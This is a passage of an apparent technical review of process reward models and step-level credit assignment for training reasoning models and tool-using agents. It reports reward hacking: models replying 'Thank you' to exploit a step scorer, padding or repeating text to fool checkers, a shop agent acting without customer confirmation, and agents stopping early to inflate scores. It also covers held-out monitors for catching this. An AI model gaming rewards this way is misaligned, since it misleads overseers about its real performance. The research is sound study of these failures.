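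Weakest-step scoring made training much more stable than adding the step scores. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter scorer on PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started with an average accuracy of 39.5% on five mathematics benchmarks. When they added the scores, training collapsed at update 25, and average accuracy was around 30% by update 80. With weakest-step scoring, training remained stable for over 200 updates and the best version reached 49.3%.

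But at update 270 the answers suddenly got worse while the step scores rose. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The scorer rated each step without any information about whether more would follow, so a polite remark scored well because it contained no mistakes. Hacking appeared in every run that relied on step scores alone.

Another form of hacking came from the baseline, the value that training subtracts to compare an attempt with others. In one version, training subtracted at every step the average step score of the other attempts. This penalized attempts with many steps, so the model learned to write everything as one long step. Spreading the baseline over tokens instead of steps fixed this.

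Checking final answers on about a tenth of the training problems kept training stable and gave the best results. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the step rewards for another model, training collapsed at update 365. Four updates earlier, the model had begun to produce long, repetitive attempts that the answer checker accepted as correct. Giving these attempts zero reward hardly helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition detector missed. The process reward model didn't catch the repetition either, since its training data contained no such examples.

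### Do final answers contain enough information?

If final answers provide enough information for training, a developer can avoid these risks by not using step scores. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from outcomes can be nearly as efficient as learning from step labels.

Suppose the total reward for an attempt is the sum of hidden rewards for its steps. Two openings, A and B, lead to the same position, which has two possible endings, C and D. The total is 0.7 for A then C, 0.5 for A then D, 0.4 for B then C, and 0.2 for B then D. Even without scores for individual steps, these totals imply that A is worth 0.3 more than B and C is worth 0.2 more than D.

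The theorem extends this idea to a fixed collection of n recorded attempts with H steps each. The learner finds step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals, then uses them to predict how well a new model would do. Ignoring constants, the error in that prediction is at most:

H^1.5 × √(coverage × log(number of candidate reward functions) / n)

Coverage compares how often the new model and the model that produced the recorded attempts reach a given position and take a given step there. It is the largest ratio between those two frequencies over all positions and steps. The number of attempts needed grows in proportion to coverage and to the cube of their length, so the growth is polynomial rather than exponential. The proof assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that a position contains everything relevant to what follows.

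Coverage is the main problem for language models. If a position is the entire text so far, different openings never lead to the same position. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie note that for models that write token by token, this kind of coverage essentially reduces to coverage of whole attempts. If a new model is 10% more likely than the old one to choose each of 100 tokens, it is about 13,800 times as likely to write the whole passage. So the theorem is useful for long attempts only if the learner can treat different texts with the same content as the same position.

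The same three researchers helped show that learning from outcomes can take far more attempts than learning from step rewards. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar positive result for a model that gathers its own attempts. But it also gives a two-step task where the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. With a reward for each step, it grows only with the square of the number of features.

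Emadi asks how much the final answer can reveal about one earlier step. The analysis groups texts by meaning and assumes that the next meaning depends only on the current one. It also assumes that each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad start, because it might repair the bad one or spoil the good one. If at most a fraction η of the evidence survives each step, the number of outcomes needed to judge a step is at least roughly:

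1 / (η^(steps remaining) × initial difference)

The initial difference measures how far apart the good and bad versions are immediately after the step. If it is 0.1 and η is 0.9, a million outcomes are enough to judge a step up to about 110 steps from the end. If η is 0.7, the limit is about 32 steps. With η at 0.9, doubling the outcomes adds fewer than seven steps.

Emadi argues that this doesn't contradict Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's theorem, because coverage grows exponentially with length in deep reasoning. That is plausible for raw text but less convincing when texts are grouped by meaning, because a small set of states that blur into one another is usually easy to cover.

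A better explanation is that the two results concern different goals. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie bound the error in overall performance, while Emadi bounds how well outcomes can identify a bad step. Suppose a bad opening lowers the chance of success only from 50% to 49%, because the model nearly always repairs it. Emadi's bound implies that detecting this drop reliably would take at least 2,000 outcomes, but never detecting it would lower accuracy by only one percentage point. If the opening lowered the chance to 20%, detecting it would take far fewer outcomes. Many small losses could still add up over a long attempt.

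This suggests that outcome rewards may be enough to produce right answers while still leaving many unsound steps. Similarly, Uesato and colleagues found that two methods had nearly equal rates of wrong answers on school problems but very different rates of flawed reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that outcome rewards encourage models to guess an answer and then check it, since this can earn more reward than giving up and as much as a proper derivation. It recommends penalizing flawed reasoning as well, but confirming the cause would require a controlled training experiment.

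When step scores come from completions, rewarding each step for how much it changes the chance of success preserves the best behaviour, as with the shaping rewards described earlier, but Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that rewarding the chance itself can favour worse behaviour. For example, an attempt that spent five steps at a chance of 0.8 would earn a total of 4.0, while one that reached the right answer in a single step would earn 1.0.

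### What controlled comparisons found

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for attempts more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. It raised accuracy to 63.7%, compared with 53.8% for an outcome reward. Mixtures of the two reached 61.1% with 90% of the weight on the process reward, 57.4% with 50% and 49.3% with 10%. The last result is worse than using the outcome reward alone, possibly because the two rewards conflicted or because of ordinary variation between training runs.

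The large gain probably depends on having reference solutions. They give the model much more information than a final answer does, but a valid solution that uses a different method may get little credit.

The process reward also seems to have made the reasoning worse. On 45 questions, 22% of the process-trained model's attempts were logically sound, compared with 40% after outcome training, 56% before training and 60% for the mixture with 90% process reward. The process-trained model's attempts were also the furthest from the reference length. These results contradict the study's abstract, which reports more valid steps and lengths closer to the reference. The process reward counted matching calculations and didn't check whether they formed a coherent argument. The sample is small, but a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem.

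*S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained three models to alternate between solving a problem and verifying the solution. Its process reward scored every proposed solution and every verification against the known answer, while its outcome reward scored only the last solution. The next table combines the results of all three studies and shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five benchmarks for Cheng and colleagues and seven for Ma and colleagues.

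| Study | Model | Before | Outcome | Process | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palandye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33.1 | 53.8 | 63.7 | 49.3 to 61.1 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7 | 40.3 | 38.2 | not tested |
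| Ma and colleagues | Qwen2-7B | 42.4 | 44.1 | 44.2 | not tested |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.3 | 62.4 | 62.0 | not tested |

The evidence is weak for Ma and colleagues' conclusion that process rewards help weaker base models more. Their example is Qwen2-7B, which scored only 0.1 points higher with the process reward than with the outcome reward. Llama-3.1-8B started with a lower average and did clearly better with the outcome reward. Cheng and colleagues' results don't show the pattern either, since their smallest model was the only one that did worse with process rewards than with outcome rewards, though only slightly.

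Process rewards had a clearer effect on the steps they scored. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own verifications rose from 61.6% to 74.6% with the process reward and to 66.5% with the outcome reward. Yet the outcome reward gave slightly better final answers.

Cheng and colleagues give the best case for combining process and outcome rewards. The combination performed best for all three of their models, and runs with process rewards needed only about 30% as many updates as outcome training to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. However, they report the best version saved during each run, which would hide any later collapse. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combination's five-point lead over outcome rewards comes almost entirely from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The gains for Qwen2.5-7B are smaller but more convincing, because they are spread over four of the five benchmarks.

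All these models have at most 8 billion parameters, and their training was short compared with DeepSeek's. Longer training gives a model more opportunity to find weaknesses in a scorer, so a scorer that works for a few hundred updates may still fail over ten thousand.

### Testing a scorer before and during training

Before training, a developer should test whether a scorer can find mistakes and whether it can choose the best of several finished attempts. As the comparison of label sources showed, these tests can rank scorers in opposite orders. The scorer used by Cheng and colleagues did well on both but still gave high scores to "Thank you". It averaged 57.5 on ProcessBench, and when it chose among 1,024 attempts at each MATH problem, it was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for picking the most common answer.

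Neither test contained attempts like that, because no model had yet been rewarded for writing them. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) notes that the weaknesses of process reward models remain understudied and cites evidence that these models often rely on superficial consistency. A developer can look for such weaknesses by editing existing attempts and scoring them again. Moving line breaks or adding a restatement should not raise the score, and changing a correct value to a wrong one should lower it. An empty or irrelevant reply should score badly.

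Once training starts, the developer needs fresh labels on the model's current attempts. Suppose a scorer wrongly gives high marks to 1% of the original attempts and judges the rest correctly. It would be 99% accurate on a test set drawn from those attempts, but training would make the wrongly rewarded ones more common, and they could eventually become most of what the model writes. People or a strong judge should label new samples at regular intervals, without seeing the scorer's marks. The samples should include some of the highest-scoring attempts, where hacking is most likely to appear. With 400 independently sampled steps, the standard error of the agreement rate between the scorer and the labels is at most 2.5 percentage points.

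The developer also needs a held-out judge whose scores never enter the reward. If the training score rises while the held-out score falls, the model is probably exploiting the scorer. In the run that ended in "Thank you", the held-out judge was a final-answer check. Cheng and colleagues recorded its results without using them for training, and those results revealed the failure at update 270. Where answers are not available, a judge from a different model family is better than a larger version of the scorer, which may make the same mistakes. If the developer repeatedly uses the held-out judge to choose which version of the model to keep, the judge can no longer provide an independent final test.

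The held-out judge should look for sound reasoning, not just a convincing style. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that rewarding plausible-looking steps can teach a model to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Rewarding how written reasoning looks can also make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer.

To find out whether the step scores help, the developer should also train the same starting model on the same problems with an outcome reward alone. Both runs should use the same total computation, including the computation used to label and score steps.

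## Judging steps when the model uses tools over many turns

Most of the step scores described so far apply to written reasoning, where a mistake affects only the text that follows. An agent's steps also include actions, such as searching the web, running a command or issuing a refund. These are harder to judge because some cannot be undone, some may fail through no fault of the agent, and a search result may only become useful many turns later.

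### Actions that cannot be undone

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing (such as reading a file), those that can be undone exactly, those that can be compensated for at a cost, and those that are permanent (such as emailing the wrong customer).

Labels based on the chance of success can miss harmful actions. If an agent deletes someone's file by mistake and then completes its task, completions from just after the deletion will mostly succeed, so the deletion will be labeled as fine. Completions are also harder to collect, because each one needs its own copy of the environment as it was at that point. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) saves the environment's state to compare different actions from the same position. Its training signal includes a separate term for the probability that the environment accepts an irreversible action without the required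 authorization.

A developer still has to know which actions are irreversible. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a provider mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that the standard treats these labels as advisory.

Rewarding a model only for the final result can make its behavior worse. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), the reward for a simulated shop assistant depended only on the final state of the shop's database. The assistant learned to go ahead even when the customer's confirmation never reached it.

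### When the environment is at fault

If a search service goes down during one of eight attempts, that attempt will probably fail, and GRPO will penalize every token in it. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) separates such faults from the model's own reasoning errors by injecting ten kinds of fault, including tool failures, delays and corrupted output, while keeping the model and task the same. In ordinary training nobody knows which faults occurred, so a judge has to infer them from the record.

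### Evidence that becomes useful later

*Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied what a model that answers questions with a search tool learns from outcome rewards. Between 38% and 51% of the tokens in searches that led up to the correct answer's first appearance came from attempts that still ended in a wrong answer. An outcome reward generally penalizes these searches along with the wrong answer.

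Suppose three of five attempts find a page containing the answer, but only one of the three uses it correctly. Of the other two, one answers correctly from memory. Each right attempt scores +1.22 and each wrong one −0.82, so the three attempts that found the evidence score a total of −0.41. Training will then tend to discourage searching, even though the searches found the answer. On one benchmark, outcome training of a 3-billion-parameter model raised accuracy, but the share of right answers supported by retrieved evidence fell from 84.0% to 42.9%.

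Liu and colleagues' method keeps the outcome score but adjusts it by up to 10% for each token. In a failed attempt, a search that found the answer gets a smaller penalty, and the wrong answer gets a larger one. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 37.4% to 43.1% for the small model and from 46.3% to 52.6% for one with 30 billion parameters. The method counts a search as successful if the correct answer appears anywhere in the results. This is easy to check, but a page can contain the word "Paris" without supporting the claim in question.

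Crediting the right search matters. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) tested this by shuffling search credits between attempts at the same question. Compared with shuffling, giving each search its own credit raised the average F1 score by 2.12 points for one kind of credit and 3.12 for another.

*STAMP* (2026) gives credit to the step that first found a document whose evidence was later verified during the attempt, even if the attempt failed. Finding the same document again earns nothing. This discourages repetition, but it gives no credit for preparation, such as converting a file so that another tool can read it. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) credits preparatory calls, using hand-built graphs of the evidence needed for 191 tasks.

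### AgentProcessBench

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides a large set of human step labels for tool-using tasks. Five models each attempted 200 tasks, which gave 1,000 attempts with 8,509 steps. A step is one message from the agent, including any tool calls. The tasks came from four benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that need several facts), GAIA (harder research questions), BFCL (calling software functions) and τ²-Bench (customer service).

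| Label | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Correct and advances the task | Calling the right tool, or correcting an earlier mistake |
| 0 | Reasonable but with little effect | Trying a valid link that returns an error, or restating a plan |
| −1 | Wrong or harmful | Inventing evidence, breaking a policy, or repeating a failed action without a real change |

Like PRM800K's neutral label, the 0 label covers steps that are acceptable but not very useful. Here it also keeps exploration and failures outside the agent's control from being labeled −1. Repeating the same failed action normally changes the label from 0 to −1, much like *LAMB*'s rule on retries.

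Once a step is wrong, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to an unrelated part of the task. If an agent wrongly decides that an order qualifies for a refund, calculating the refund correctly and issuing it both get −1. This prevents the agent from getting credit for carrying out a bad decision well.

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja et al., 2025) avoids the problem in another way. Annotators corrected each wrong step before the model continued, so later steps never depended on an uncorrected mistake. This makes each label easier to interpret, but the attempt is no longer one the model would have produced alone, and it never shows the model recovering from its own errors.

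#### How far people agreed

Two experts labelled each attempt in AgentProcessBench and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was 0.767. The experts then settled their disagreements by discussion.

However, both experts saw official solutions and suggested labels from three language models, which might have influenced them in the same direction. To test this, a separate group relabelled 100 attempts without the models' suggestions and matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mainly made the work easier. This is plausible because the final labels matched each model's on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, but the suggestions' influence could also explain part of the five-point drop in agreement.

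Annotators may agree less on longer tasks. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) asked annotators to find the critical error in failed attempts. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.91 for customer-service attempts, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 for programming attempts, which averaged 120.

The labels also show how often an outcome reward is wrong about individual steps. In failed attempts, 25.5% to 64.3% of steps were correct, depending on the benchmark. In successful attempts, 3.8% to 14.0% of steps were incorrect.

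### How well models judge the steps

Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as judges. The table shows some of the results. The last column also credits a judge for correctly finding no error.

| Judge | Step labels matched | First error located |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 72.8% | 59.6% |
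| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 58.9% | 44.4% |

The step scores are less impressive than they look because about 63% of all the steps are correct. A judge that labelled every step +1 would do better than several of the smaller models. The problem is worse when errors are rarer. In the benchmark of computer-use agents in *SeekJudge* (2026), only about 500 of 5,000 steps are errors, so a judge that accepted every step would be about 90% accurate. That benchmark therefore uses F1 on the error steps instead of accuracy.

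Locating the first error is harder partly because errors carry forward. Suppose an attempt has ten steps and everything from the fourth onwards is labelled −1. A judge that assigns −1 only from the sixth step still matches eight of the ten labels, but it misses the decision that caused the failure. Accuracy at locating the first error also dropped more with length, falling by 11 to 22 points on the longest quarter of attempts, compared with 4 to 13 points for step labels.

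Some tests of the ability to find a faulty step are much too easy. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined a benchmark in which researchers had inserted an error into each attempt. In one part of the benchmark, choosing the last step that contained any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. AgentProcessBench avoids this shortcut by using mistakes the agents made themselves.

The judges had the most trouble recognizing neutral steps and often labelled them +1. Whether a search was useful may depend on what the agent does with it later. The instructions are also inconsistent, because the judge must use only what was known at the time but may give a false statement a 0 if nothing later relies on it. Only about 5% of steps are neutral, so a judge can do badly on them and still get a high overall score. This is a serious weakness when training against wasted effort, because the neutral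 label covers harmless but unproductive steps.

Training can improve a judge of tool-using agents, but perhaps less easily than a judge of mathematics. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had a model write out its checks, label each step and predict whether the attempt succeeded. They rewarded it only for predicting the outcome correctly. A 4-billion-parameter model's score on ProcessBench, the mathematics test described earlier, rose from 60.3 to 85.2, but its accuracy at locating the first error on AgentProcessBench rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. The researchers' theory predicts a weaker effect when the outcome doesn't depend mostly on whether the steps are correct, which is often the case for agents.

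### Why stopping early can look good

Qwen3-4B-Instruct had the lowest success rate of the five agents in AgentProcessBench, but a relatively high share of its steps were correct because it tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before making many more errors.

Rewarding an agent for the share of its steps that are correct would encourage it to stop as soon as a task became difficult. For example, a weak agent might take two correct steps, make a mistake and stop. A stronger agent might take four correct steps, make a mistake and then take five more steps that depend on that mistake. Neither completes the task, but the weak agent scores 67% and the stronger agent, which got further, scores only 40%. Rewarding the number of correct steps instead would encourage the agent to add unnecessary steps, so either measure also needs a reward for completing the task.

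### Choosing between finished attempts

Step labels can still help choose between finished attempts. *AgentProcessBench* tested this on a set of GAIA tasks, with eight attempts at each task. One method picked the first attempt that the judge marked as successful. A two-stage method used the judge's step labels to choose among the attempts marked as successful. The last column shows results for the two-stage method when the judge assessed each step independently, without carrying errors forward.

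| Judge | Outcome only | Outcome, then steps | Two-stage, errors not carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 43.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 35.9% | 50.9% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 49.1% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 56.6% | 64.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 56.6% | 58.5% | 52.8% |

Adding step labels improved results with every judge. A perfect judge would have reached 77.4%, well above the 49.1% from taking the most common answer.

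Carrying errors forward helped the two stronger judges and hurt the weaker one, probably because the rule turns one verdict into many labels. When a judge correctly spots a serious mistake, the whole attempt drops in the ranking, but wrongly rejecting an early step may lead it to reject a good attempt.

However, the percentages are consistent with a test of only 53 tasks. If so, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning solved seven more tasks with the rule, Gemini solved three more, and DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning solved two fewer. The first difference suggests the rule may help, but the other two could easily be chance.

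### New sources of step rewards

Several methods from 2026 use step rewards to train the agent itself. They differ mainly in where the reward comes from.

#### The environment's next response

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) judges each action by what happens immediately afterwards. A passing test suggests that the action worked, while an error message or a user repeating a request suggests that it didn't. A judge model reads the action and what followed, then scores the action several times as +1, 0 or −1. For general tasks, training adds the average score to the outcome reward.

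The response can also contain a correction, such as a user saying that the agent should have checked a file first. The judge turns this into a short hint, and training makes the agent's output more like what it would have written after seeing the hint. With simulated users who had simple style preferences, the agent learned those preferences in about 10 sessions using both scores and hints, compared with 14 using scores alone and 30 using hints alone.

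This approach works best when mistakes have immediate, visible effects, but a command that deletes the wrong file may report success, and a useful search may show no benefit until ten turns later. The method also compares actions with the same step number in different attempts, although two agents may be in completely different situations by the fifth step. Hosting the judge takes extra computing resources.

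#### Separate scores for compliance, adaptation and progress

A single action can be both useful and wrong. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove a song from every playlist. The agent has seen the song in two playlists but records only one of them and removes the song from that one. It has made progress but misused information it already had.

Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ProCAP*, therefore have a judge give three separate labels:

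- Compliance is whether the action follows the task's requirements and limits.
- Adaptation is whether it uses the available information correctly.
- Progress is whether it adds something lasting.

Progress earns +0.5 and good use of information +0.3, while going backwards or misusing information earns −0.6. The method adds the largest positive value to the largest negative one, so the playlist action gets 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Compliance can only lower this credit. If the action had broken a core requirement, its credit would be −0.9 no matter how much progress it made. Training then subtracts the group's average credit and adds the difference to the outcome score, so a group in which every attempt fails can still provide a signal.

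With the same judge model, ProCAP scored higher on average than TRIAGE, an earlier method that gives each turn a single label. ProCAP averaged 50.4 and TRIAGE 44.5 with a 4-billion-parameter agent, and 65.1 and 59.7 with a 9-billion-parameter agent. The methods also differed in how much of the attempt the judge saw and how heavily they weighted its labels, so separating the labels may not explain the whole gain.

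ProCAP relies on the judge and on values that the researchers set by hand. The judge matched reference labels 74.2% of the time, but those labels came from another AI model. A separate program caps credit at −0.1 for any action that triggers a recognized error message. In one attempt, this cap penalized a crash that had revealed a real bug.

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the judge should see the turns after the step it is judging. Showing the judge five later turns raised task success from 51.3% to 54.5% when the judge could not see the agent's reasoning, but lowered task success from 51.5% to 49.7% when it could. Later turns may help the judge identify useful actions, but they also add material it could misread.

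#### The agent's own attention

*ATTNSR* (2026) needs no judge. As a language model writes, its attention determines how strongly it draws on each earlier part of the text. The method starts from the agent's final step and traces these links backwards to estimate how relevant each earlier step was. It then divides a small additional reward among them:

total for the earlier steps = 0.25 × confidence × (outcome − running average outcome)

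Suppose the attempt fails, the average outcome is 0.6 and the confidence is 0.8. The total is then −0.12, and a step with half the relevance gets −0.06.

On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, failures fell from 24 to 8 out of 274. A control that gave more reward to later steps, regardless of attention, left 21 failures. This suggests attention provided useful information, although the control also left out the confidence adjustment. There was no clear gain on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Each result comes from a single training run.

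The method assumes that the steps the agent attended to most deserve most of the credit or blame. But attention measures a step's relevance, not whether it helped, and the outcome alone determines whether the step is credited or blamed. If an agent finds the right document and then misreads it, the search that found the document may get one of the largest penalties.

#### Paying only for new progress

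In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to work through series of images, where they must record information before an image disappears. A program divides each task into subgoals and checks whether the agent has the evidence for each one. The agent earns reward only when its verified progress changes, and it loses some reward for errors.

With five equal subgoals, completing one earns 0.2. Keeping it complete earns nothing more, and losing the evidence of completion subtracts 0.2. If the agent were instead rewarded for total progress at every turn, a subgoal completed on the second of ten turns would earn 0.2 nine times, or 1.8. The agent could then collect most of its reward from easy early subgoals.

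In a test on 500 tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model had a completion rate of 25.8% when it was rewarded only for new progress, 23.8% with no progress reward, and 22.6% when it was rewarded every turn for its total progress. Rewarding total progress every turn was apparently worse than giving no progress reward.

This is the easiest of the four signals to check, but it requires a program with the subgoals, their order and the correct evidence specified in advance. Researchers can write such a program for tasks they generate from annotated images. For an open-ended research task, writing one might be harder than doing the task.

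#### Comparing the results

| Source of the step reward | Main assumption | Test | Outcome reward only | With step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next response (Wang and colleagues) | The response shows whether the action was good | Mathematics with tools | 19% | 25% |
| | | Graphical interfaces | 31% | 33% |
| Three separate labels (Zhong and colleagues) | A judge can tell the three qualities apart | Average of three benchmarks, 4B model | 46.3 | 50.4 |
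| | | The same, 9B model | 55.2 | 65.1 |
| Attention (*ATTNSR*) | Steps that attract attention deserve the credit or blame | Household tasks | 91.2% | 97.1% |
| New progress (Chen and colleagues) | A program can verify every subgoal | Image tasks completed with valid evidence, 7B model | 48.5% | 60.0% |

The rows use different models and tasks, so they don't show which method is best. Wang and colleagues tested their graphical-interface agent on the tasks it was trained on, so its small gain is weak evidence for their method.

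*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, warns that the step signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may share the same assumptions about progress. ViStep-RL's completion rate is an example, because it requires the same evidence that the training reward rewarded, while the comparison model was rewarded only for its final answers. The agent's share of correct final answers also rose from 58.0% to 67.5%, which is better evidence that the step reward helped with the task itself.

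## Extending the signals to subjects without checkable answers

Most of the methods described so far need a known answer at some point, if only to see whether a completion ends correctly. Subjects differ a great deal in how much anyone can check:

| Subject | What someone can check | How |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step | A program applies the rules of logic |
| Numerical mathematics and code | The result | A program compares the answer with a known one or runs tests |
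| Science and medicine | Some claims | Experiments, patient outcomes and published guidelines, often slowly |
| Law, policy and essays | Citations and a few facts | Mostly human judgement |

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* argues that medicine, finance and science need supervision of the reasoning. A right answer reached through flawed reasoning can still harm a patient, and feedback on results often arrives late. But the steps are also harder to check in the subjects further down the table. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that rewards become more vulnerable to exploitation and shared errors as they depend less on independent evidence.

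### What a proof checker leaves open

Lean, a proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. This check establishes whether a step is valid, but not whether it was worth taking. For example, a solver trying to prove that 3 ≤ 10 may replace that goal with two new ones, 3 ≤ 20 and 20 ≤ 10, which together would imply it. Lean accepts this step, although the second goal is false and the solver will have to backtrack. Lean would also accept a hundred true lemmas unrelated to the goal.

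Rewarding every accepted proof step would encourage padding. Once a proof is finished, a program can find its unused lemmas, but some of those may have been reasonable detours. While the proof is unfinished, the trainer still has to estimate the chance of success and decide how much effort is worth spending.

### Early evidence of transfer

Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM800K reward model on questions from recent American exams, which were too new to be in the pre-training data. For each question, the reward model chose one of 100 attempts:

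| Exam | Questions | Trained on step labels | Trained on final answers | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The reward model trained on step labels did best on every exam, but most of the questions were close to its training data. More than half were mathematical, and the AMC is one of the competitions that supplied the MATH problems behind PRM800K. Selecting answers with this model got about 27 more questions right than taking the most common answer, and about 17 of those were on the AMC. In chemistry and physics together, the gain was seven questions out of 105. Lightman and colleagues describe the difference from the training data as modest and say they don't know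 how far the result extends beyond mathematics.

### Step scores outside mathematics

Later tests found that reward models trained on mathematics helped much less in subjects far from it. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, tested a leading model of this kind on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. They took a vote among 16 attempts at each question, weighting each attempt by the lowest score the reward model gave any of its steps. Compared with an unweighted vote, this added 4.8 percentage points in mathematics, 2.9 in physics and 2.0 in chemistry, but only between 0.2 and 0.4 in biology, law, history and philosophy.

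They then trained a reward model on all 14 subjects, using a judge model to label about 84,000 attempts. In law, the reward model's gain over an unweighted vote reached 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for the mathematical model. But the labels depended on an answer key. The researchers manually checked 90 attempts and estimated that about 75% of the labels were right. When they removed the right answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the judge's instructions, its agreement with their own verdicts on the attempts it had first accepted fell from 83% to 7%. The law questions in MMLU-Pro also have one right option each, so the result is only weak evidence about open-ended legal advice.

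*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared step scores with scores for whole attempts on the same 14 subjects. In mathematics, with human labels from PRM800K, ordinary reward models did better when trained on steps than on whole attempts. Across the 14 subjects, that advantage disappeared. The best method was a model that wrote out a check of the whole attempt and gave one verdict, but it took over 100 times as long per attempt as an ordinary reward model.

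Lee and colleagues give two main reasons: automatic step labels are noisy, and step scores accumulate errors in long attempts. Step-based models also did badly on attempts that contained a mistake but still reached the right answer. This is a flaw when the models are used to choose answers, but not necessarily when they are used to check the reasoning.

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the reasoning directly. Human annotators marked the first mistake in 3,595 attempts in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. The table compares F1 scores on this set with those on ProcessBench, the mathematics test. Abductive reasoning means inferring the cause of something observed.

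| Model judging the steps | Mathematics | Physics | Biology | Abductive reasoning | Average of all nine subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 34.6 | 22.9 | 3.9 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 48.7 | 33.6 | 8.5 | 37.4 |
| VersaPRM (8B) | 51.5 | 31.0 | 44.3 | 40.0 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 80.1 | 67.2 | 58.1 | 69.7 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, with reasoning | 84.4 | 69.2 | 62.8 | 73.0 | 64.4 |

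Part of the drop may come from length, since the attempts average 13.7 steps, compared with 7.1 in ProcessBench. But the differences between subjects are too large and uneven for length to explain the whole drop. A lack of subject knowledge is one likely cause. When the first mistake was a false statement about the subject, the four best process reward models missed it 67% of the time, versus 29% for the four best general-purpose models.

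The labels are also less certain than in arithmetic. Three annotators worked on each attempt, and the researchers discarded about 15% of the data, partly because no two annotators agreed. All three agreed on 76.4% of the remaining attempts. Each annotation took about ten minutes and cost $2, for questions that had known answers and needed only a bachelor's degree. Labelling steps in specialist medicine or law would cost much more.

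A reward model trained on one specialist subject can reject too many correct steps. *MedPRMBench* (2026) found that a published medical reward model caught 83.8% of wrong steps but often rejected correct ones, giving it an overall score of 56.1%. Training with this kind of reward model would discourage a lot of sound clinical reasoning.

Another option is to train on exact labels from a formal subject and hope that the skill transfers. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) generated step labels from formal planning problems. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model averaged 28.8 on Sun and colleagues' test, almost the same as the 28.7 of the best mathematical model of that size. Exact labels for planning don't give a model the knowledge of biology it lacks.

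### Weighing labels by agreement in biology

Biologists can sometimes check a model's conclusion by experiment, but only an expert can tell which step of its explanation was wrong. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali et al., 2026) studies questions such as whether suppressing one gene in a particular cell line changes the activity of another. The final answers were known, but having experts label millions of reasoning steps would have been too expensive.

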